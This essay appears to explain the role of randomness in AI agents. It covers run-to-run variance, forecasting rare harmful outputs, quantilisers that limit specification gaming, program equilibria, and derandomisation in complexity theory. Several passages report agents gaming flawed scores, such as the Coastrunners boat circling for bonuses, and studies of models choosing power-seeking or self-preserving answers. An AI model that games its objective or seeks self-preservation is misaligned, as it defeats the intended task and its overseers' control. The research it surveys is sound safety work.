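Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 1,000 tasks. Nobody can predict whether it will succeed at any particular task, but its overall score has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points.

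Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found that an agent's results on individual tasks can vary between runs even when its overall score barely changes. In their test, the agent does each of 16 coding tasks with a neutral simulated user and again with a rude one, which makes 32 test points. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks every time on 15 points, never on one, and only sometimes on the other 16. But its overall quality index, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of just 0.94.

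Cancellation explains only part of this because there are so few test points. Applying the formula to their counts gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate. The quality index averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model that reviews the agent's work, so a 6-point change in the pass rate moves the index by only one point. The reviewer's scores varied less than the pass rate, which accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index.

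The formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 on MM-ToolSandBox if the model had the same 41.5% chance of passing each of the 258 tasks. The observed standard deviation was lower, which suggests that the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed many of them. But three runs are too few to be sure, since a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 7.6 points.

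Bjarnason and colleagues, in a larger study cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, found somewhat more variation. They ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two temperatures, on 500 software repairs. A configuration's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

A stable overall score helps a developer compare two models, and it helps a company that handles thousands of different requests and only needs to predict how many will fail, but a customer with one request learns very little from it.

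### Small errors over many steps

An agent that works through a long task has many chances to go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability 99%, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each one right 99.99% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
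|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents often don't meet these assumptions. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten reduces a 1% error rate per step to 0.1%, so it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per step, the average risk is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks.

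Extra steps can even help if the agent uses them to think or check its work. In MM-ToolSandBox, GPT-5.4 took about 28 steps per task with reasoning off and succeeded 29% of the time. With reasoning set to high, it took 36 steps and succeeded 42% of the time. The 37% figure therefore applies to an agent that can't recover from its mistakes, and task length alone doesn't predict whether an agent will finish.

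### Rare failures in a billion uses

Even a very low failure rate produces many failures over enough uses. A failure that happens once in a million uses will happen about 1,000 times in a billion. A test of 1,000 runs would miss it 99.9% of the time, and even a million runs would miss it 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

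Measuring a low failure rate takes more runs than ruling it out. After n runs, the estimate of a failure rate P has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nP), so an estimate that is typically within 10% needs about 100 observed failures. If P is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall index because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average score. They note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

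In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk from far fewer queries. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time, but the model's token probabilities can show how likely it was to do so. For each test query, they calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

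The method works in three steps:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.
3. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, then convert it back into a probability.

The line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the next table, an invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

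| Number of queries | Highest probability of the harmful answer | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Besides the danger from the worst query, small risks can add up across many queries. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where the product runs over all the queries. For 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this probability is about 63%.

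Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, although such answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

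The experiments tested these forecasts only up to 1,000 times beyond the test data, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend a million times beyond it. The method also assumes that later users will send the same kinds of queries, but attackers change theirs when an attempt fails. The forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

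Several papers have since extended this work, although *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at a very early stage. One approach is importance sampling, which oversamples failures and then corrects for the oversampling, as Vul and colleagues suggested for high-stakes choices. If the altered sampling produces a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model does, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples drawn this way gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries.

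*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuned models. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token scores, which makes a suppressed failure common enough to measure. It then uses that measurement to estimate the failure rate in the actual model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses the more practical problem of how to divide extra runs among prompts that a tester has already tried a few times, in order to find failures the first runs missed.

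Rare failures can come from bias rather than noise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems with many combinations of numbers, and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on such inputs. If a model fails on an input every time, the failure is bias, and removing the randomness would not prevent it.

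Testers may also never see the inputs that cause failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a failure so rare that a million test prompts would probably contain no case of it, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. It warns that forecasts can go wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, and that deliberately provoking severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. It proposes training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The training procedure repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small sample and a much larger remainder, uses the sample to forecast the highest risk scores in the remainder, and measures the error. The worst failures of models trained this way were much easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or performance.

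## The case that randomness can make an agent safer

An agent that does the same thing every time can still do harm if its designer left something out of its goal. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. The program maximised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same bonus repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

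More capable agents are better at finding such loopholes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in a simple model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an approximate version of the intended goal will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify the goal in astronomical detail. In the same model, limiting the agent's capabilities enough makes the approximate goal useful again.

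One way to limit an agent is to make it choose partly at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a version that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work.

### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Taylor's agent, a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as how likely a human would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions a human might take.

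Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantiliser's probability of taking it, and c(a) a harm that the score overlooks, which is never negative. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

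Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a human would do serious harm once in 10,000 choices, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action is in the top 1%. The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if harmful actions get high scores.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy can do better if the designers know only the average harm of the base distribution. If a strategy makes some action r times as likely as the base does, all the harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then be r times the base level. To guarantee that expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level, a strategy must therefore keep each action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. A quantiliser gets the highest score within that limit by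 giving the top actions as much probability as it allows.

### Why a fixed choice loses the guarantee

Suppose a human is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it does harm at most 1% of the time. An agent that always takes the same action, whether the top-scoring one or the 37th-best, does harm every time if that action is the harmful one. Carey points out that if the possible actions form a continuous range, each has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how badly a fixed choice can turn out.

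The convexity argument still applies here. If the harmful action is equally likely to be any of the top 100, a fixed choice also has a 1% chance of being harmful. The random draw keeps the risk to 1% even without that assumption. The assumption is least plausible for the top action, because the error that hides an action's harm may also have raised its score.

As with the perturbed leader, if the agent drew once and repeated that action forever, the average would be unchanged, but there would be a 1% chance that every action it took was harmful.

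Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested agents on a grid of 25 squares. Up to four goal squares were worth 0.9 each, and one faulty square appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An agent that took a random action 10% of the time and another that used softmax choice both did badly because of the faulty square. Quantilising agents, which choose at random among the squares that look good enough, did better. With four goal squares, choosing among them and the faulty square with equal probability earns 0.72 on average.

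### Best-of-n as an approximate quantiliser

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that output y wins, assuming no two outputs have the same score:

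probability that y wins = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

They also analyse a method that keeps drawing until an output reaches a set score. If a fraction q of outputs reach it, this takes 1/q draws on average and gives exactly the same results as a quantiliser. So a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes about as many draws as best-of-100, and both can multiply harm by at most 100. If there are many possible outputs and each is unlikely, the quantiliser's output scores higher than 99.5% of base outputs on average, against 99.0% for best-of-100. But best-of-100 stays closer to the base distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

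Both methods can make results worse if they select too strongly for a high score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, one of which is rare and scores higher than it should because of a flaw in the scoring.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
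| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always picks C, the worst answer. The next table shows the average true quality of the chosen answer in this example, calculated with the formulas above.

| n, or 1/q | Quantiliser | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Mild selection helps because it removes B. As selection gets stronger, C makes up more of what remains, and at q = 0.02 the quantiliser can draw only C.

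In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues observed the same pattern on school mathematics problems. Accuracy first rose with n and then fell, because the reward model that scored the answers overrated some bad ones. They prove that this can happen whenever n is large, and give another sampling method that avoids it. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing from a smaller top fraction can lower quality if very large errors in the score are more common than very large differences in true quality.

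### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is only useful if the base distribution is very safe. If a human does harm in 5% of cases, a factor of 100 gives a limit of 500%, which rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. It also cautions that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the three-answer example, a designer who saw only the scores would see them improve down to q = 0.02.

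The proof also assumes the score omits only harms. If it can omit benefits too, one action's large hidden benefit could offset another's large hidden harm in the base average. The quantiliser might then discard the beneficial action and keep the harmful one. Carey proves that no strategy except plain imitation has any guarantee in this case.

Carey tested quantilisers on a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play for each. Neural networks learned to imitate the highest-scoring recordings. Agents trained only to maximise the score exploited its flaws in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot. But quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and the pinball game, even though pinball was the only task in which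 the guarantee applied. A trained network only approximates the distribution in the proof. Someone replying in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. An agent with a 1% risk per choice has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 100 independent choices, compared with 1% for a human with a 0.01% risk per choice.

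The increase can be far larger if harm comes from a combination of steps. Each step can become 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of T steps can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q = 0.1, a ten-step sequence that a human would follow once in 10 billion attempts could become certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices, but assumes that the costs are independent. The agent could instead quantilise over whole plans, which limits the increase for the whole ten-step sequence to a factor of 10. If that increase were spread evenly across the steps, the agent could discard only the bottom 21% of options at each one.

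A quantiliser might also build or hire an agent that maximises. MIRI argues that this is unlikely if the base distribution assigns such delegation a very low probability. But *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantiliser has no special reason to pass on its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents.

### Being unpredictable to an opponent

Randomness also protects an agent from people who would exploit its habits, just as it protects a penalty kicker who picks a side at random. A kicker who shoots left 60% of the time succeeds only 40% of the time against a goalkeeper who has noticed the pattern.

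When targets differ in value, the best random strategy protects the more valuable one more often. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two stores each night, one holding goods worth 30 units and the other 10, and a thief empties a store if nobody is watching it. If the guard watches the richer store with probability g, the thief can expect 30(1 − g) units from that store or 10g from the other. These are equal when g is 75%, and the expected loss is then 7.5 units whichever store the thief chooses. A guard who always watches the richer store loses 10 units a night once the thief notices, and one who always watches the other store loses 30.

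The guard can announce the 75% in advance as long as the thief can't see the nightly draw. Businesses often hide the whole strategy instead. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that trading firms don't want to reveal how their programs work, because trading is usually close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Secrecy can protect a predictable strategy too, but only until an opponent works it out.

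The argument depends on an opponent who adapts. If the thief always goes to the richer store, the guard should watch it every night and lose nothing, whereas watching it only 75% of the time would lose an average of 7.5 units a night. If nobody is trying to exploit the agent, the convexity argument applies and mixing gains nothing.

Randomizing also does harm when others need to predict what the agent will do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and each pick a side at random will block each other half the time, while drivers who always keep left will pass safely. An agent that deals with both opponents and partners therefore has to tell them apart, or limit its randomness to choices its partners don't need to predict.

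### Simulations that end

Randomness can even help partners predict each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) studies a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to make the choice, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. In one form of the game, each player either takes 1 unit (defects) or gives the other player 3 units (cooperates). Two cooperators get 3 units each and two defectors get 1 each, but a player gains 1 unit by defecting, whatever the other does.

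If two players each submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, cooperation is stable because neither player can gain by submitting something else. But a single extra space in one program's code would make both programs defect. It seems more natural for a program to simulate its partner and copy what the partner does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither ever acts.

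Oesterheld's program avoids the endless loop with a random step:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the partner.
2. Otherwise, simulate the partner's response to this program and do the same.

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The chance of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero, and the average number is:

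(1 − ε) / ε ≈ 1/ε

With ε = 0.05, a program runs 19 nested simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of runs reach 100. The innermost program cooperates without simulating its opponent, the one above copies that move, and so on up to the real program. Both players therefore cooperate every time, and chance affects only how long they take, as in a Las Vegas procedure.

A partner that always defects can exploit the random step, but only slightly. It receives 3 units with probability ε and always takes 1 unit for itself, for an average of 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.15 units, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Defecting does no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3, the limit given by Oesterheld (2022) in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer.

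A deterministic counter could also end the loop, for example by cooperating after 20 levels. But a partner that could read the counter could tell a simulation from the real game, then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. With the random step, every level receives the same input. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares this to a repeated game with a fixed chance of ending after each round, so no player knows which round is last.

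A deterministic program can also solve the problem by searching for a proof that its partner will cooperate, and cooperating if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and Oesterheld shows that they also cooperate with the randomised program. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because running a large neural network is straightforward, while proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

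The simulations can still waste much computation. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld agrees that most of the back-and-forth between two such programs is pointless, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a partner that stops simulating after one second and defects, so cooperation can fail just because a run takes too long. The randomised program also cooperates with partners that would cooperate whatever it did, even though it could get 4 units by defecting against them.

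With three players the method fails because each program must simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05, so the simulations multiply. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of simulation in advance. Each program passes a shortened sequence to its simulations, so every chain ends.

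Every player can read these programs in full without knowing how deep the next run will go. Similarly, a guard can publish the 75%, and a quantiliser's designers can publish q and the base distribution, without making the next action predictable. An outsider can still calculate how likely each action is, or an upper limit on the expected harm if the base distribution is as safe as its designers believe. But checking that an agent follows its published rule takes many observations. After 1,000 nights, the share spent at the richer store would still have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

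## Whether the noise can be removed, and at what price

For more than twenty years, programmers tested large numbers for primality with random draws, and nobody knew a deterministic test that was guaranteed to be fast. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one. Its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Programmers still mostly use the random test because the deterministic one is much slower in practice.

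Complexity theorists ask whether every fast randomised procedure has a fast deterministic replacement. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a randomised program can solve within the same limit while answering each input correctly with probability at least 2/3. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because a majority vote over repeated runs can make the probability of error as small as desired. Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a program can ignore its random bits. Most researchers expect the two classes to be equal.

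In 1978 Leonard Adleman showed that a fixed string of bits can always replace the random draws for all inputs of a given length. Suppose the program repeats its work until its chance of error on every input is below 1 in 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so a random string gives a wrong answer on fewer than one of them on average, and some string must give no wrong answers. As with the convexity argument, the proof doesn't show how to find that string. A program could try every string and take the majority answer, but with a million random bits it would need 2^1,000,000 runs.

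### Turning a hard function into a short seed

A pseudorandom generator, in this theory, is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no small circuit can distinguish from random bits. (A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, built for inputs of one length.) With such a generator, removing the randomness takes two steps:

1. Run the program once for every possible seed, using the generator's output in place of the random bits.
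2. Return the most common answer.

Running the program on every 40-bit seed takes about a trillion runs, however many random bits the program uses. The majority answer is right for every input. With the input fixed, the program is a small circuit that takes only the random bits, and it is right for at least 66.7% of truly random strings. No small circuit can distinguish the generator's output from random bits. If this means the generator changes that share by at most 10 percentage points, the program is right for at least 56.7% of the seeds.

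Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson built a pseudorandom generator from a hard function. Suppose f turns ℓ bits into one bit, and no small circuit can predict f(x) noticeably better than a coin toss when x is random. Then x followed by f(x) looks to any small circuit like ℓ + 1 random bits, but producing it takes only ℓ. To get many more bits, the generator applies f to the bits at many sets of ℓ positions in one seed, chosen so that any two sets share few positions.

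For example, a seed of 10,201 bits fills a grid with 101 rows and 101 columns. Each selection takes one bit from every column, in the row given by a quadratic formula modulo 101. There are 101³ such formulas, or about a million, and any two agree in at most two columns. The generator produces one bit from each selection, so it produces about a million bits, any two of which share at most two seed bits.

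If a small circuit could distinguish this output from random bits, then by an argument of Andrew Yao's, another small circuit could predict one of the output bits from the earlier ones with better than even odds. Once we fix every bit of the seed that the predicted output doesn't use, each earlier output depends on at most two of the remaining bits, so a table with four entries can replace it. This gives a small circuit that predicts f better than a coin toss, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard.

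In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson weakened the assumption. They showed how to turn a function that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input into one that small circuits can predict barely better than by guessing. Pyne and Tell (2026), in *Using Hardness vs Randomness to Design Low-Space Algorithms*, state the condition as requiring that some problem solvable by a program in 2^O(n) steps needs circuits of at least 2^(0.01n) gates at every input length n. The 0.01 could be any positive constant. If the condition holds, P equals BPP. As Shaltiel (2026) points out in *An Introduction to the Hardness vs. Randomness Paradigm*, theorems of this type usually show that if one problem is hard, so is another, whereas here the hardness of one problem makes others easy.

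The condition seems plausible because theorists have already proved that some problems in this class take exponential time for any single program that handles all input lengths. It could fail only if circuits built separately for each length did far better on every problem in the class. But the lower bounds proved so far for circuits are still far smaller than the theorem needs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a recent advance that Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed in an OpenAI paper of November 2026, an argument that a circuit needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to find out whether a list contains duplicates. Earlier bounds for similar problems grew only in proportion to n. If a were 1, the new bound would be about 133,000 gates for n = 10,000, whereas an exponential bound such as 2^(0.01n) would be about 10³⁰.

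Even if P equals BPP, the deterministic replacement may be useless in practice. For the seed to be short enough, the generator must allow overlaps of up to log₂ m positions, where m is the number of random bits the program uses. Each of the m tables in the proof then has up to m entries, for a total of up to m², so computing f must take more than about m² gates. If f takes only 2^(0.01ℓ) gates, ℓ must be at least 200 log₂ m. The seed has at least ℓ bits, so there are at least m²⁰⁰ possible seeds, and the replacement runs the program once for each. For a program that uses 1,000 random bits, that is at least 10⁶⁰⁰ runs. This still counts as polynomial time because the exponent, 200, is fixed. A harder function would allow a much shorter seed.

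### A belief about hardness that failed

People accept the condition partly because nobody has found circuits that would refute it. In October 2026, a hardness belief with similar support turned out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns formulas that join many short clauses with AND, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR. It holds that finding out whether such a formula can be true takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers relied on it. OpenAI refuted it with a method whose number of steps is, apart from a much smaller factor:

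2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The saving in the exponent is tiny at practical sizes. If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 97% of n for a million variables. It falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog where *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* appears, expects no version of the method ever to beat the programs people already use for such formulas.

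The refutation doesn't affect the condition for P = BPP, which needs only one hard problem from a very large class. It also doesn't give faster methods for all NP-complete problems. It doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into a formula takes too many variables. But it weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because so many people have failed to solve it quickly. Bill Gasarch, the blog's other author, counted four of his favourite hardness beliefs that AI systems had settled that month. Three were false, although two of those were off by very small margins. One was the belief that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Anthropic found a method that takes n^1.9992.

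If the assumption behind P = BPP were false, a deterministic program that relied on it could give wrong answers without warning. Pyne and Tell describe a safeguard for programs with little memory. Before using the generator, the program tries to compress the hard function's table of values into a small circuit. If it succeeds, it outputs the circuit, which disproves the assumption. If it fails, the generator's answer is certain to be right. Nobody knows how to do this for fast programs in general. Pyne and Tell note that a general version would be a major result, since it would turn every Monte Carlo procedure of this kind into a Las Vegas one.

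### What the permanent implies for testing polynomials

A different lower bound does help with one randomised procedure, the test that compares two formulas at a random point. In 2003 Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo linked a deterministic version of this test to the difficulty of computing the permanent. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. An n × n determinant takes about n³ steps with a method from school algebra, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent.

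On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no such method exists for arithmetic circuits, a result known as VP ≠ VNP. Three independently built checkers confirmed Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where Ω leaves a positive constant in the exponent unspecified. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but only slowly. If the constant is 1, the bound is about n^2.7 for n = 1,000,000.

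Kabanets and Impagliazzo's generator works like Nisan and Wigderson's, but with numbers instead of bits. It takes many selections from a short list of numbers, the seed, arranges each selection as a matrix and computes its permanent. Suppose a small circuit computed a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but is zero at every point the generator produces. The permanent would then be a root of an equation with a small circuit, and a known factoring method would turn that circuit into a small circuit for the permanent. If the permanent requires large enough circuits, no such polynomial exists, so trying every seed is a reliable deterministic test of whether a small circuit's polynomial is zero everywhere.

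How long the test takes depends on how hard the permanent is. Suppose the polynomial comes from a circuit with s operations and its degree is at most a fixed power of s. The permanent must then need more than some fixed power of s operations. If its matrix has m rows, the new bound guarantees this when (log m)^(4/3) is at least a constant times log s, so log m has to be about (log s)^(3/4). The number of seeds grows exponentially with a fixed power of m, so the whole test takes at most:

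2^(2^O((log s)^(3/4))) steps

This running time grows more slowly than 2^(s^ε) for any ε above zero, so deterministic testing doesn't need fully exponential time, but it still grows much faster than any fixed power of s. Leaving out constants, it is about 2⁷⁰⁰ steps for a circuit with a million operations, while the random test evaluates the circuit at one point. A lower bound of the form 2^(mᶜ) for the permanent, with c above zero, would reduce the time to 2 raised to a fixed power of log s.

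Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the opposite direction: if a fast deterministic test exists, then either the permanent is hard for arithmetic circuits or some problems in a very large class called NEXP have no small Boolean circuits. For two decades this helped explain why nobody had found such a test, since finding one would also have proved a lower bound that seemed out of reach. The first alternative is now a theorem, so this is no longer a reason for pessimism.

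P versus BPP itself is a harder problem, because a program can do more than add and multiply. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* explains that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the corresponding bound for Boolean circuits, which might compute the permanent more efficiently. VP ≠ VNP therefore doesn't supply the hard function that Impagliazzo and Wigderson need. Shaltiel presented P = BPP as a conditional result in August 2026, and neither VP ≠ VNP nor the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis removes the condition.

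One special case of polynomial testing did become deterministic in 2026. Suppose an employer has n workers and n jobs, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. A matrix can represent this with a separate variable for each suitable pair and a zero for every other pair. Every worker can be given a different suitable job exactly when the determinant is nonzero for some values of the variables, and processors working in parallel can check this quickly by trying random values. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a deterministic parallel method by Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, which answers a question from the 1980s.

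### Randomness in programs with little memory

In October 2026, OpenAI answered the parallel question about memory by proving that L equals BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, enough to store a few positions in the input. BPL is the class that a randomised program can solve with the same memory limit, in a polynomial number of steps and with an error probability of at most one third.

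In an older special case, a robot has to find out whether it can get from one room to another in a building with n rooms, and it can remember only a few room numbers. In 1979 Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues proved that the robot can wander at random, because after about n³ moves it has probably visited every room it can reach. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a deterministic method that also needs only logarithmic memory.

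Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026) describe slower progress for BPL as a whole in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*. A simulation from 1983 used memory proportional to (log n)², and in the 1990s Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to (log n)^1.5. The only later improvement before OpenAI's proof was very small. Ignoring constants, the 1983 simulation needs about 400 units of memory for an input of length one million, and Saks and Zhou's needs about 90, compared with 20 for the randomised program.

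*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) recounts that the proof was among 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. The field was moving quickly. Fortnow had drafted a blog post, *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), to explain why proofs about complexity classes are so hard to write in Lean, but OpenAI released a Lean proof of this result before he published it.

OpenAI's theorem covers programs that read each random bit once and must store it in memory to use it again. Cheng and colleagues extended it to programs that can reread each random bit a fixed number of times. If a program can reread its random bits without limit, removing the randomness still requires an unproved hardness assumption. The limit on rereading matters for testing polynomials, because a variable may appear many times in a formula and must have the same random value each time.

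*NL = UL* (Hoza, November 2026) removes a related use of randomness. An earlier method for searching a network of one-way links with little memory gives the links weights so that only one route is shortest. Random weights work, but nobody knew how to calculate suitable ones in so little memory until Hoza showed how.

Removing the randomness may take much more time even when it takes little extra memory. A deterministic program that stops can't repeat a state, so with S bits of working memory it can run for at most about 2^S steps. With three times the memory, it could run for up to the cube of that number. The theorem also doesn't affect Icard's coin-guessing agent, whose memory can't grow with the input.

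### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

Turning off a language model's random draws doesn't remove all the noise, because rounding makes the token scores depend slightly on the order in which the chip adds numbers.

In the 2025 study that got 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests, Thinking Machines found that the differences usually came from changes in the batch of requests the server processed together. Engineers had often blamed the chip's many cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. But the standard programs for running a language model add numbers in a fixed order for any given batch, so the same batch gives the same result every time. The batch's size varies with how many other people are using the server.

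The simplest fix would be to process every request alone, but this would lose most of the benefit of batching. To produce the next token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. With 32 requests, separate processing would take 32 readings instead of one for each round of tokens.

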